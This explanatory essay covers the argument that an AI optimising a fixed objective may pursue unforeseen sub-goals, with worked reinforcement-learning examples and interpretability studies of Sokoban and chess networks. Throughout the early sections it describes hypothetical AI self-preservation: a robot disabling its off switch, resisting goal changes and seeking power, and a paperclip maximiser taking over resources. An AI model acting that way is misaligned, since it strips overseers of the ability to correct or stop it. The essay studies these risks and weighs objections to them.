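# Why a superintelligence trained to maximise a fixed objective might pursue sub-goals its creators did not foresee

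## What is the argument, and who first made it?

Some computer scientists and philosophers argue that a capable enough artificial intelligence (AI), given a single objective, would pursue intermediate goals that nobody gave it. Their standard illustration is a robot that fetches coffee. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described it in 2016 in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, an article for Scientific American. The robot's only instruction is to bring the coffee. It cannot do so if someone switches it off on the way or, as Russell (2017) put it on a slide, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The robot therefore has a reason to disable its off switch, and perhaps to get rid of anyone who might interfere. On Russell's account, self-preservation follows logically from the errand, even though nobody programmed a survival instinct.

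The robot is a simplified example of an argument about superintelligence, a term that the philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to define. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) applies it to any intellect that far outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and scientific creativity. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, does not qualify because it could only play chess. A corporation does not qualify either, because it does many things worse than a single person and hardly counts as one intellect.

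An objective is what people build or train a system to achieve, stated as a reward, a score or a utility function (a rule that gives better outcomes higher numbers). A final goal is what the system pursues for its own sake, and it may differ from the objective. A sub-goal, or instrumental goal, is a state the system pursues because it helps to reach something else. If the robot's final goal is to deliver coffee, then getting to the kitchen is a sub-goal, and so is having a disabled off switch. An optimiser is a system that searches possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective. None of these terms implies that the system has feelings. Saying that a system values something means that the thing affects which option the system picks.

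Designers of modern AI systems seldom write the behaviour by hand. In reinforcement learning, as Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) explain in *Artificial Intelligence*, the system attempts a task and receives a reward, a signal of how well it did. The training procedure then adjusts the system to do better, and the cycle repeats enough times to make the system highly competent. The designers choose the reward but not how the system earns it. They also do not write a final goal into the system, so it may end up with any goal that happened to produce well-rewarded behaviour.

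### The six premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. The trained system pursues a fixed objective.
2. It chooses actions by their predicted effect on that objective, so useful means gain value.
3. Its world model (its internal representation of how its actions change its surroundings) and its actions reach beyond the task.
4. It is strong enough to find and carry out plans that use such means, and the plans pay.
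5. Its designers have not foreseen all of these plans and excluded them.
6. Nothing else the system values outweighs them.

If all six hold, the system will pursue some sub-goals that its creators did not foresee.

Each premise can fail on its own. The first requires that the system have a goal and keep it as it learns and when people object. High ability guarantees neither. Bales and colleagues describe the disagreement over goals. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith expects goal-directed systems because they are useful for complex tasks, while the engineer Eric Drexler maintains that people can build advanced AI without goals of this kind and would do better to. The second premise can fail if a robot has only learned a string of responses (left at the door, stop at the counter), because it could deliver coffee for years without its survival affecting what it does. But a robot that compares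 predicted futures would have a reason to avoid being switched off if its predictions included the switch, since it would deliver no coffee in the futures where someone pressed it.

Premise 3 covers that "if". Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from a Utrecht University site, argues that a program's goals have no meaning outside the search space in which its designers defined them, so more computing power could never lead a chess program to act on the outside world. This is a good objection to careless versions of the argument, but it doesn't rule out the case of a system whose search space includes the outside world, and premise 3 restricts the argument to that case.

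Premise 4 depends partly on whether disabling the switch is worth the time it takes. If nobody is near the switch, stopping to disable it only delays the coffee. Premise 5 would fail if the designers could list and forbid every objectionable plan in advance. Premise 6 would fail if the robot also cared enough about the people around it, or about obeying them.

### From Wiener to Russell

No single person came up with the whole argument. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, traces the general fear to Samuel Butler, who predicted in 1863 that machines would come to hold supremacy over their makers. In 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing discussed keeping machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. Neither explained how giving a machine an objective could lead to trouble.

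Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), supplied part of the argument. His paper *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) attacked the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. His evidence was machines that learned to play checkers. Each machine rated legal moves by a weighted sum of factors, such as pieces gained or lost and the mobility of the pieces. From time to time it reviewed the record of past games, calculated which weighting best matched the games it had won, and resumed play with the new weighting. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat the person who had programmed it, using tactics that could be quite unforeseen, though it remained clumsy in the endgame.

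Wiener then asked what happens when the score is wrong. A machine for conducting nuclear war would have to learn from war games, because it could not learn from real nuclear wars. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice the nation. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner by making bottles that can't be sold. Wiener advised us to be quite sure that the purpose put into the machine is the one we really desire.

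This contains the gap between the machine's objective and what people wish for. It also contains much of premise 5 and a reason for it, which is that the machine works faster than its operators can understand what it is doing, so they may learn too late that they should have turned it off. The paper does not describe a machine that resists being turned off. Wiener compares intelligent machines to clever slaves who end up dominating their masters, but he gives no reason why a machine that makes bottles would come to dominate people.

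The statistician I. J. Good came closer in 1970, in a passage that Muehlhauser reproduces. Good imagined a machine that recommends its own operators, proposes generous pay for them, picks older men who do not fear losing their jobs, and eventually replaces them with robots so that nobody can switch it off. He concluded that people should watch the motivation of such machines. The passage does not tie this behaviour to any particular objective. In Thomas J. Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P1*, a self-improving program adopts both survival and gathering resources as sub-goals.

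Bostrom's 2003 paper introduced the argument's best-known example, the paperclip maximiser. A maximiser is an optimiser that always takes the option with the highest expected score, however small the gain. Bostrom imagined a well-meaning team that makes a mistake in designing a superintelligence's goal system, so that its top goal is to make paperclips. The superintelligence turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal. The example shows that an innocuous objective can have extreme effects when nothing limits the quantity, though not that any real system would have such a goal.

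The paperclip example has a second reading that matters for premise 1. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who used the example on a mailing list, meant a system whose designers gave it some goal other than making paperclips, but whose internal processes settled on one that looks arbitrary to a human being. The designers may therefore state the right objective and still get a system with a different final goal, whereas in Bostrom's version they state the wrong objective. Premises 2 to 6 then apply to the goal the system actually has, and the designers are less able to predict its sub-goals because they are reasoning from the wrong goal.

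The computer scientist Steve Omohundro first made the general argument. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), he set out to refute the idea that AI systems with harmless goals will be harmless. In the accompanying conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever that goal is and whether the system runs on neural nets or theorem provers. He told the audience that even a chess-playing robot would try to stop you from unplugging it. He called such tendencies drives, and expected them in any sufficiently advanced system unless someone explicitly counteracted them. Earlier writers had told stories about particular machines, but Omohundro made the general claim that a system with almost any goal could be expected to seek survival and resources.

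Omohundro also gave a reason to believe premise 2. A system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, spending time and energy without improving its position by its own standards. A system that could rewrite itself would have an incentive to remove such faults where the repair took few enough resources, and in the limit it would maximise expected utility (the utility of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability and added up). Philosophers dispute this step. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, adopts expected-utility maximisation as a working assumption but doubts that optimisation will drive every capable agent towards it. The argument for self-preservation needs much less theory, and Omohundro has never understood why people resist it. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro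 (2016) reported that his nine-year-old nephew followed the logic without trouble, while adults in his audiences had stood up, red in the face, to scream objections.

Four years after Omohundro's paper, Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is that some sub-goals, called convergent, would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. If the thesis is right, a person who knows almost nothing about a superintelligence's final goal can still predict something about its conduct. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of their other aims, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

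Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, applied the argument to the ordinary practice of building AI rather than to a hypothetical superintelligence. When a system optimises a function of *n* variables, but the objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*, the system will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. Suppose a coffee robot is scored only on delivery time. If the straight line to the kitchen crosses a flower bed, the robot will go through the flowers to save one second, because damaging them does not lower its score. In the same statement, which the research group AI Impacts reproduces in *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*, Russell added that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep existing and to acquire resources in order to carry out its assigned task.

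In later lecture slides, Russell traced the fault to a definition. AI researchers call a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its own objectives, but people benefit to the extent that those actions achieve human objectives. When the two sets of objectives differ, a more intelligent machine produces a worse outcome. This diagnosis was Russell's main addition, and it suggests a different kind of repair, giving up the fixed objective of premise 1 and building machines that start out uncertain about what people want.

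### Intelligence without wisdom or malice

Bostrom's second thesis of 2012, the orthogonality thesis, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, so a machine cleverer than any human could still have the final goal of making paperclips. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and a search for good plans can serve any end. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan superbly. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon replied in 2021 that a truly general intelligence would also reflect on its goals and revise them towards ethical coherence. Bales and colleagues answer that many capable people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without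 any such self-examination. More recently, *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argued that the thesis does not apply to large language models, because they absorb human values along with human knowledge from the text they learn to imitate. This argument bears on which goals real systems are likely to have, and so on premises 1 and 6, but it would not refute a claim about what is possible in principle.

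Because of orthogonality, the argument also does not assume that the AI is malicious. The coffee robot has nothing against the person who reaches for the switch, and would treat a closed door the same way. Yudkowsky's much-repeated line, quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, is that the AI neither loves you nor hates you, but can use your atoms for something else. He added that an AI that did love you would leave your atoms where they are, which is premise 6 again. In his article, Russell dismissed the Hollywood story of spontaneously evil machine consciousness as silly. The argument does not require the machine to be conscious, only to be good at getting results.

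### Unforeseen sub-goals and catastrophe

The six premises support a modest conclusion, that a system might pursue sub-goals its creators did not foresee. A coffee robot that hoards clean cups to save itself trips would meet that description if nobody had expected it to. Many writers want to establish a much stronger conclusion, that a superintelligence with the wrong goal would permanently disempower or destroy humanity. Critics have concentrated on the step from the first conclusion to the second.

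In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that certain things would be *useful* for many goals, that many agents would *pursue* them, and that agents would pursue them far enough to cause a catastrophe. Money is useful for nearly everything Thorstad wants, and he hopes for a monthly salary. It does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that the usefulness of self-preservation for many goals does not yet show that agents with those goals are likely to pursue it. Both objections are sound against anyone who infers pursuit from usefulness alone. Premises 4 and 6 are meant to close that gap, and they need evidence of their own.

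One of Russell's examples shows how much the argument depends on premise 6. A superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours, because that is the quickest way to run the trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would do this. It refused, on the ground that the point of curing cancer is to save lives and end suffering. A model's answer in conversation is weak evidence of what a far stronger system would do over months of independent work. Still, the reply counts against the assumption that a machine must take instructions literally, and anyone who uses the cancer example now has to explain why competing values would not stop the system.

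Even if an AI system did seek power, Tarsney, who defends the claim that power is useful for most final goals, says that the argument for catastrophic risk needs two further premises. The first is that developers cannot be very confident, before they deploy a new system, that they have trained the tendency to seek power out of it. The second is that a power-seeking system with superhuman abilities would be a catastrophic danger, because it would succeed and leave people powerless, because achieving its final goals would be ruinous, or because the best way to gain power would involve harming people. He is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves, mainly because he does not know whether the first of these premises is true.

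## How can one objective produce sub-goals that nobody wrote down?

According to premise 2, a system that chooses actions by their predicted effect on its objective will also come to value useful means. Reinforcement learning makes this claim precise with the value function, which gives the total reward a system can expect to collect from a given state onwards. A state that gives no immediate reward can therefore have a high value if it is likely to lead to reward later.

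The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, connects the two:

V(s) = max over actions of [reward + discount factor × expected V(next state)]

Here *V(s)* is the value of the current state, *s*. The *reward* is what the system receives for the action it takes now. The *expected V(next state)* is the average value of the states that the action might lead to, with more likely states counting for more. The *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1, reduces that average because those states lie in the future. At 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it arrives one step later and 0.81 if two steps later. *Max over actions* means calculating the sum for every available action and keeping the largest result.

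V appears on both sides, so the value of each state depends on the values of the states that can follow it. If a state brings no reward of its own, the reward term is zero and all of the state's value comes from what it leads to. The people who write the objective therefore only have to put a reward at the end of the chain, and the equation gives values to the earlier states. Most real systems are trained to approximate these values rather than solve the equation exactly. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how learning systems break up long tasks, notes that an exact solution is impractical when there are very many states or when nobody knows how the environment will respond.

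Inherited value doesn't depend on rewards or discounting. Tarsney gets the same result from a decision tree, a diagram that branches at each choice and chance event and ends in final outcomes. His agent assigns utilities only to those outcomes, but if it maximises expected utility, every earlier point in the tree also has a value, equal to the expected utility of the best strategy available from there.

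### When charging pays

Suppose the coffee robot is in the kitchen with a cup and a low battery. Its designers give it a reward of 1 for handing over the coffee and nothing for anything else. It can set off at once on a trip that takes one step and succeeds with probability 0.5. If the trip fails, the battery dies in the corridor and the robot never gets a reward. The robot can instead spend one step charging first, which raises the probability of success to 0.9.

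The calculation starts from the end. A robot that has reached the desk with the cup collects its reward, so that state is worth 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the other values are:

- setting off at once: 0 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 1) = 0.45
- having a charged battery: 0 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 1) = 0.81
- charging first: 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729

Charging first wins, so the robot goes to the charger. The objective does not mention a charger, but charging is now a sub-goal.

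With a discount factor of 0.5, setting off at once is worth 0.25 and charging first is worth 0.225. The robot therefore leaves on its low battery and no longer has charging as a sub-goal, although the charger works as well as before. If *g* is the discount factor, charging is better when *g*² × 0.9 is greater than *g* × 0.5, which means *g* must exceed 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. If charging took three steps instead of one, *g* would have to exceed 0.82. A system with a higher discount factor will thus pursue slower and less direct means. At a discount factor of 1, delay does not reduce the value of success, and a maximiser would charge even if that raised its chance of success only from 0.5 to 0.501.

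The impatient robot also illustrates Thorstad's point that something can be useful to an agent that doesn't pursue it. At a discount factor of 0.5, a charged battery is still worth more than a low one (0.45 against 0.25), but not enough to justify the extra step.

The off switch works the same way. Suppose a robot has a good battery, is certain to deliver unless someone switches it off, and can disable the switch in one step. Disabling it increases the robot's expected discounted reward only if the chance of being switched off is greater than 1 minus the discount factor. That means a chance above 10% when the discount factor is 0.9, and above 1% when it is 0.99. Premise 4 requires that the plans increase expected discounted reward, and here that depends partly on the discount factor the designers choose. This is somewhat reassuring if the trained system discounts the future as its designers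 specified, but premise 1 does not guarantee that.

### Planning from the goal backwards

In the example, the values came from someone who already knew all the probabilities. A working system has to find its sub-goals by itself, and the oldest way to do this in AI is explicit planning. In *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon (1958) described what became known as the General Problem Solver, or GPS. They wanted a computer model of how people solve problems in any domain, according to the textbook chapter *An Information Processing Perspective on Problem-Solving*.

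The General Problem Solver (GPS) used means-ends analysis. The program compared the present situation with the desired one, picked a difference, and looked for an operation that reduces differences of that kind. If it could not apply the operation yet, creating the conditions for it became a sub-goal. The program treated each sub-goal in the same way, which could lead to further sub-goals. If a coffee robot worked like this, it might start with the coffee in the kitchen and the person at a desk. Carrying the cup to the desk would remove the difference, but carrying requires a charged battery, so if the battery was low, the robot would make charging a sub-goal.

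*General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, a reference page, reproduces part of a run in which GPS turned one logical formula into another using a fixed set of rules. At one point GPS tried to apply a rule to the left half of its formula, which had the wrong form for that rule. It generated Goal 9, to reduce that difference, but rejected it as "No easier than Goal 6". It then tried a different rule and produced "(P or Q) and R". The target was "(Q or P) and R", so only the order of the letters was wrong. GPS set a sub-goal of fixing the left half, applied a rule that swaps the letters, and finished at Goal 16. Newell and Simon had supplied the rules and the method for choosing among differences, but not the sub-goals, which the program generated from the differences between the formula it had and the one it needed.

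Some current systems plan in ordinary language. In the language agents that Tarsney describes, a user states an objective, a language model drafts a plan, and the surrounding software carries it out and updates it in response to feedback. People can read the sub-goals in such a plan, but it may not include everything that affects the system's behaviour.

### Learning from delayed reward

A planner needs a model of what its actions will do. Temporal-difference learning needs only experience. The robot stores an estimate of each state's value, starting at zero, and corrects the estimate after every step:

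new V(s) = old V(s) + step size × [reward + discount factor × V(next state) − old V(s)]

The error in brackets is the gap between the old estimate and one made a step later, based on slightly more information. The step size sets how much of that gap to close. Suppose the step size is 0.5, the discount factor is 0.9, and the robot happens to charge and then deliver successfully three times in a row.

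| | Kitchen, low battery | Battery charged | At the desk with the cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After run 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After run 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After run 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |

In the first run, only the last state's estimated value changes, because the reward arrives there. In the second run, the robot moves from the charged state to a desk that now has an estimated value of 0.5, so the charged state's estimate rises by half of 0.9 × 0.5. In the third run, some of the value reaches the kitchen. If the robot keeps practising this route, failed trips included, and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, the estimate for the charged state settles at 0.81, the same figure the Bellman equation gave. The robot reaches it without anyone telling it what a battery is for. Similarly, the chess engine AlphaZero came to value pieces after training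 only on the results of games.

To decide between charging and leaving, the robot needs an estimate for each action as well as for each state. Q-learning, a widely used method, stores these estimates and corrects them in much the same way. Other methods adjust the policy directly, making an action more likely if high reward tends to follow it. A robot trained this way might charge before every delivery without storing an estimate of a charged battery's value.

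This kind of learning depends on experience, so if the robot never tries the charger during training, it can't learn the charger's value. A neural network can extend what it has learned to similar states, such as a charger of another colour, but it has no experience from which to value an entirely unfamiliar kind of means. A planner with a good enough world model could find such a means before ever trying it.

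### Finding reusable targets

When a task is long, the reward may be so far away that the system almost never reaches it by accident. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, for instance, the player has to find keys and open doors. Researchers therefore build systems that work towards intermediate targets, often using the options framework. An option has three parts: a rule for where it can start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule for when it stops. "Get the key" might start anywhere in a room and stop once the player has the key. A higher-level policy chooses among options as if each were a single action. According to Klissarov and colleagues, this can reduce hundreds of small steps to a handful of decisions.

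At first, people often wrote down the sub-goals themselves. *Enhancing Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning through Change Point Detection in Time Series* (2025) gives the example of a system by Kulkarni and colleagues that improved exploration in Montezuma's Revenge by pursuing landmarks that experts had marked on the screen. More recent work tries to find sub-goals in the system's own experience. One approach looks for bottlenecks, which are small regions that the system must pass through to reach much larger ones. A doorway between two rooms is a bottleneck, and so is picking up the key to a locked door.

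Klissarov and colleagues describe several ways to find sub-goals. In 2001, McGovern and Barto compared successful runs with failed ones and gave high scores to states that tended to appear only in the successes. A year later, Menache and colleagues treated states as points in a network, linked by possible moves, and computed which links with the lowest total weight could be cut to separate the start from the goal. In a house with two rooms, the cut falls at the doorway. Stolle and Precup looked for states that appeared in the solutions to many different tasks. Reaching the doorway is a simple example of a convergent sub-goal, since it helps with almost any task in the other room.

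Once the program has found a bottleneck, it can create an option for reaching it and train that option with an internal reward. Most methods for discovering options aim at an entire state, but a useful sub-goal is often a condition that many different states satisfy. In Montezuma's Revenge, aiming at an entire state would mean trying to reproduce a whole screen when all that matters is having the key. *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (2026) argues that this is a mistake and presents a method that picks out the relevant features for each sub-goal. The method beat both a system without options and one that targeted whole states, in Montezuma's Revenge and two simpler environments.

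A system can act well without any of this machinery. Klissarov and colleagues point out that single actions are always enough to express the best policy, that a badly chosen set of options can slow learning, and that finding the options may take more work than solving the task directly. Although options show that a program can choose its own intermediate targets, a capable system may not contain a list of them.

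### Three senses of having a sub-goal

Suppose an engineer sees the robot stop at the charger before every delivery and concludes that charging is one of its sub-goals. The sub-goal could be *explicitly represented*, meaning that something inside the robot stands for a charged battery and the robot uses it to choose its moves, as GPS did with its numbered goals. It could be *implicit in the policy*, meaning that training has strengthened the turn towards the charger because deliveries tended to follow, but nothing inside the robot marks a charged battery as a target. Or the engineer could merely be *ascribing* the sub-goal to the robot. Perhaps it slows down by the charger because the floor is slippery there, and the battery charges as a side effect.

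The difference affects what the robot will do in new surroundings. While conditions stay the same, an implicit sub-goal can cause as much trouble as an explicit one. But a robot that represents "charged" as a target and can plan towards it could look for another socket if someone removed the charger. The argument about superintelligence depends on this kind of flexibility, because it includes the prediction that a system will find new means when people block the old ones.

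The engineer could start by moving the charger. A robot that represents the sub-goal should go to the new location, and a robot with a fixed habit should go to the old one. A robot that is reacting to slippery floors will still slow down wherever the floor is slippery. She could also fill the battery beforehand and see whether the robot skips the stop. These tests would provide evidence but not proof, because training in thousands of kitchens might produce a set of habits that covers all these cases.

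Stronger evidence has to come from examining the system's internals. Researchers can look for a representation of the intermediate states, check whether it changes when circumstances change, and then alter it directly to see whether the behaviour changes too. The last step is essential because a network may contain information that never affects its behaviour.

### What researchers found in Sokoban networks

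In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) carried out all three steps on a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid until each one is on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The network was trained only by reward, with no built-in world model or search procedure. It behaved like a planner, solving more levels if it had to stand still for a few steps before moving, but a large collection of learned habits might have produced the same behaviour.

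The researchers first trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the network's internal activity. For each square, the probes predicted whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. They did far better than probes given only the board, which suggests that the network had already computed the answer. The predictions, drawn as arrows, formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In one level, the network began with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers held the player still for five steps, the predicted routes matched the player's later moves more and more closely.

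Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They added the activity pattern for "never step here" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the first move of the long route to the square where that route began. The player then solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they altered. When they did the same for the path of a box, the rate was 56% to 81%. Random patterns of similar strength worked at most about a third of the time on average. The box result is weaker, but the two experiments are good evidence that the network used these routes to choose its moves.

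*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. Certain channels, each a grid of activity covering the board, store the direction in which a box or the player will move from each square. The network's weights extend these routes one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. An obstacle produces a negative signal, which the same weights carry back along the route. This erases the route's last few steps so that another can form.

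To test this account, Taufeeque and colleagues wiped the stored contents of the 59 channels that hold routes, and the rate of solved levels fell by 57.6%. Wiping the 37 other channels lowered it by only 10.5%. The larger number of route channels does not fully explain the difference, since wiping a random 37 of them still lowered the rate by 41.3%. They found similar structures in four more networks they had trained separately.

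These studies partly answer the doubt about premise 2, that a trained system might have only a string of responses. In them, training by reward alone produced a network that represents intermediate steps, revises them and acts on them. The steps are modest, such as getting a box to the square before the corner, and the network's input shows its whole small world at once. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in one other simple game, but say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

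### When a sub-goal outlives its use

A true sub-goal disappears when it stops helping. Suppose someone fits the coffee robot with a new battery, so that setting off at once also succeeds with probability 0.9. At a discount factor of 0.9, leaving immediately is now worth 0.81, while charging first is still worth 0.729. A robot that recalculates will walk past the charger without anyone cancelling the sub-goal. The agent in Tarsney's model ranks its options only by what they can still lead to, so an hour already spent at the charger is no reason to stay there.

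Learned sub-goals are harder to change. Suppose the robot learned by trial and error that charging first is worth 0.729 and leaving at once is worth 0.45. The new battery does not change those stored numbers, so the robot keeps charging first and never learns that leaving at once is now worth 0.81. Unless it sometimes tries the option that looks worse, or someone retrains it, it will keep charging before every delivery, and an observer could mistake charging for a final goal.

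A sub-goal can also become a final goal, for example when it has its own reward. Klissarov and colleagues stress that an option's internal reward is separate from the reward for the task. While the "get the key" option is running, its policy is trained to get the key, even if the door is already open. Only the higher-level policy, which decides when to start the option, connects it to the original objective.

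Designers can cause the same problem by rewarding intermediate actions they think are useful. Suppose they add a reward of 0.2 for every time step the robot spends on the charger. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying there forever is worth 0.2 + 0.18 + 0.162 and so on, which adds up to 2. Delivering the coffee ends the task and brings a reward of only 1, so the robot does better by never delivering it.

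A sub-goal can harden into a goal in its own right even when the reward is exactly what the designers intended. If every successful delivery in training included a stop at the charger, a robot that valued charging for its own sake could have earned as much reward as one that valued only the delivery. Training would then favour neither robot, and the difference would appear only when the two goals called for different actions, as it did for agents that came to value keys over the chests the keys opened. Designers can check for this by giving the robot a cup to deliver and a full battery, so that it has no need to charge, and seeing whether it still goes to the charger.

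## What does a chess engine show, and why does it never act beyond the board?

Chess engines are the best-known machines that pursue a single objective more skilfully than any person. They find intermediate goals that nobody gave them, as premise 2 predicts. But no engine has ever tried to stop its owner from closing the program, although Omohundro said in 2008 that a chess-playing robot would. Premise 3, which requires that a system's world model and actions reach beyond its task, could explain the difference.

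### How an engine picks a move

Stockfish, a free program among the strongest chess players in the world, combines a search with an evaluation. The search tries each promising move, then the replies, then the answers to those replies, for as long as time allows. The evaluation gives a number to the position at the end of each line. The program then works backwards, assuming that each player will choose their best move, until it has a number for each move it could make now. This resembles the Bellman equation, except that at every other step the opponent picks the lowest number instead of the highest. To save time, Stockfish drops a move once it finds a reply that makes that move worse than one it has already examined.

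Experts originally wrote the evaluation by hand, using chess concepts. In 2020, the developers of Stockfish announced an alternative, a neural network trained on millions of positions to estimate the result of a moderate-depth search without running it. In a test of 60,000 games, the version with the network won 24,193 and lost 8,543, and the rest were draws. According to Stockfish's documentation page *Syzygy tablebases*, the developers deleted the handwritten evaluation in August 2023. It was about 250 Elo points weaker than the network, a gap at which the stronger player takes roughly 81% of the available points.

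AlphaZero, a DeepMind system, started with no chess knowledge beyond the rules. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) describe how it works in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to 1 for a win. The search uses the probabilities to decide which moves to try first. It explores many possible continuations, passes the estimates back to the moves that led there, and returns more often to moves that look good. AlphaZero then plays the move the search has visited most.

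During training, AlphaZero played against itself, running 800 of these simulations for each move. Training then adjusted the network to bring its estimates closer to the actual results and its probabilities closer to the search's choices. The only reward was the result of the game. DeepMind used no discounting, so a win in 130 moves counted as much as a win in 30.

### What a knight is worth

AlphaZero has no table of piece values, so Tomašev and colleagues estimated one from its play. They took 10,000 games that AlphaZero had played against itself at one second a move, and fitted a much simpler formula to the results:

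predicted result = tanh(w₀ + w₁ × pawns + w₂ × knights + w₃ × bishops + w₄ × rooks + w₅ × queens)

Here *pawns* means the number of pawns the player has minus the number the opponent has, and likewise for the other pieces. The function *tanh* maps the total to a value between −1 and 1. The researchers chose the weights that minimised the average squared difference between predicted and actual results, then divided them all by the pawn's weight. This made a knight worth 3.05 pawns, a bishop 3.33, a rook 5.63 and a queen 9.5. The most common human system gives 3, 3, 5 and 9.

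They also trained AlphaZero from scratch under nine changes to the rules and repeated the estimate for each. The table shows three of them.

| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| Forcing stalemate wins the game | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Pawns can move two squares from anywhere | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawns can also move sideways | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

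The values are measured in pawns, so the low figures in the last two rows mostly reflect stronger pawns. The trades that make sense also change. In ordinary chess two rooks (11.26) are worth clearly more than a queen (9.5), but with sideways pawns they are worth almost the same (5.98 and 5.92). The objective in that version is still checkmate, but the route to it has changed, and so has how useful the pieces are for reaching it.

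These figures are averages over many games, and the right choice in a particular position can be very different. Suppose Black's king is in the corner on h8, behind its own pawns on g7 and h7, with a rook on f8. White has a knight on h6 and moves the queen to g8, next to the king. The king can't take the queen because the knight protects it, so the rook has to. The rook now fills the king's only free square, and the knight moves to f7, giving checkmate. By piece count alone, White has given up a queen worth 9.5 pawns for nothing. A search that looks three moves ahead, counting both players' moves, finds that the sacrifice wins by force.

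AlphaZero has also given up queens for nothing in return. In a version of chess that allows players to capture their own pieces, about 1% of these self-captures removed AlphaZero's own queen, mostly in positions it was already winning. The captures were unnecessary, but AlphaZero lost nothing by them because it had no incentive to win quickly. If it had valued queens for their own sake, it would have had a reason to keep them.

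### Concepts and plans inside the networks

The piece values describe AlphaZero's games but don't show what its network represents. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath and colleagues examined the network with probes, simple classifiers of the kind Bush and colleagues later used on Sokoban. They could read many human chess concepts from the network's activity, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. One was the advantage of having both bishops. According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), that concept was clearest very late in training, in the middle to late layers.

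In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), other researchers looked in AlphaZero for ideas that people did not already have. They extracted candidate concepts and kept those that they could teach to another AI system and that differed from what they found in human games. Because the concepts had no names, the researchers presented them as puzzles to four of the world's top grandmasters.

As with the Sokoban networks, the better evidence comes from experiments that interfere with the network. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, an engine modelled on AlphaZero. They switched off its search and used only the network, which picks a move in a single pass. It still plays very well, and they wanted to know whether it considers future moves or relies on rules of thumb. They collected 22,500 puzzles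 that it solved and a weaker version did not. In one, White puts a knight on g6, a pawn has to capture it, and a rook gives checkmate on h4.

The researchers replaced the network's activity for one square at a time with activity from a slightly altered position. On average, doing this at the square where White's second move would land (h4 in the example) was enough to cut the probability of the correct first move from, say, 50% to 13%. Doing it at the most sensitive of the unrelated squares would have cut it only to about 37%. A probe could also identify White's best second move with 92% accuracy. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and they deliberately chose puzzles that were hard to solve without looking ahead.

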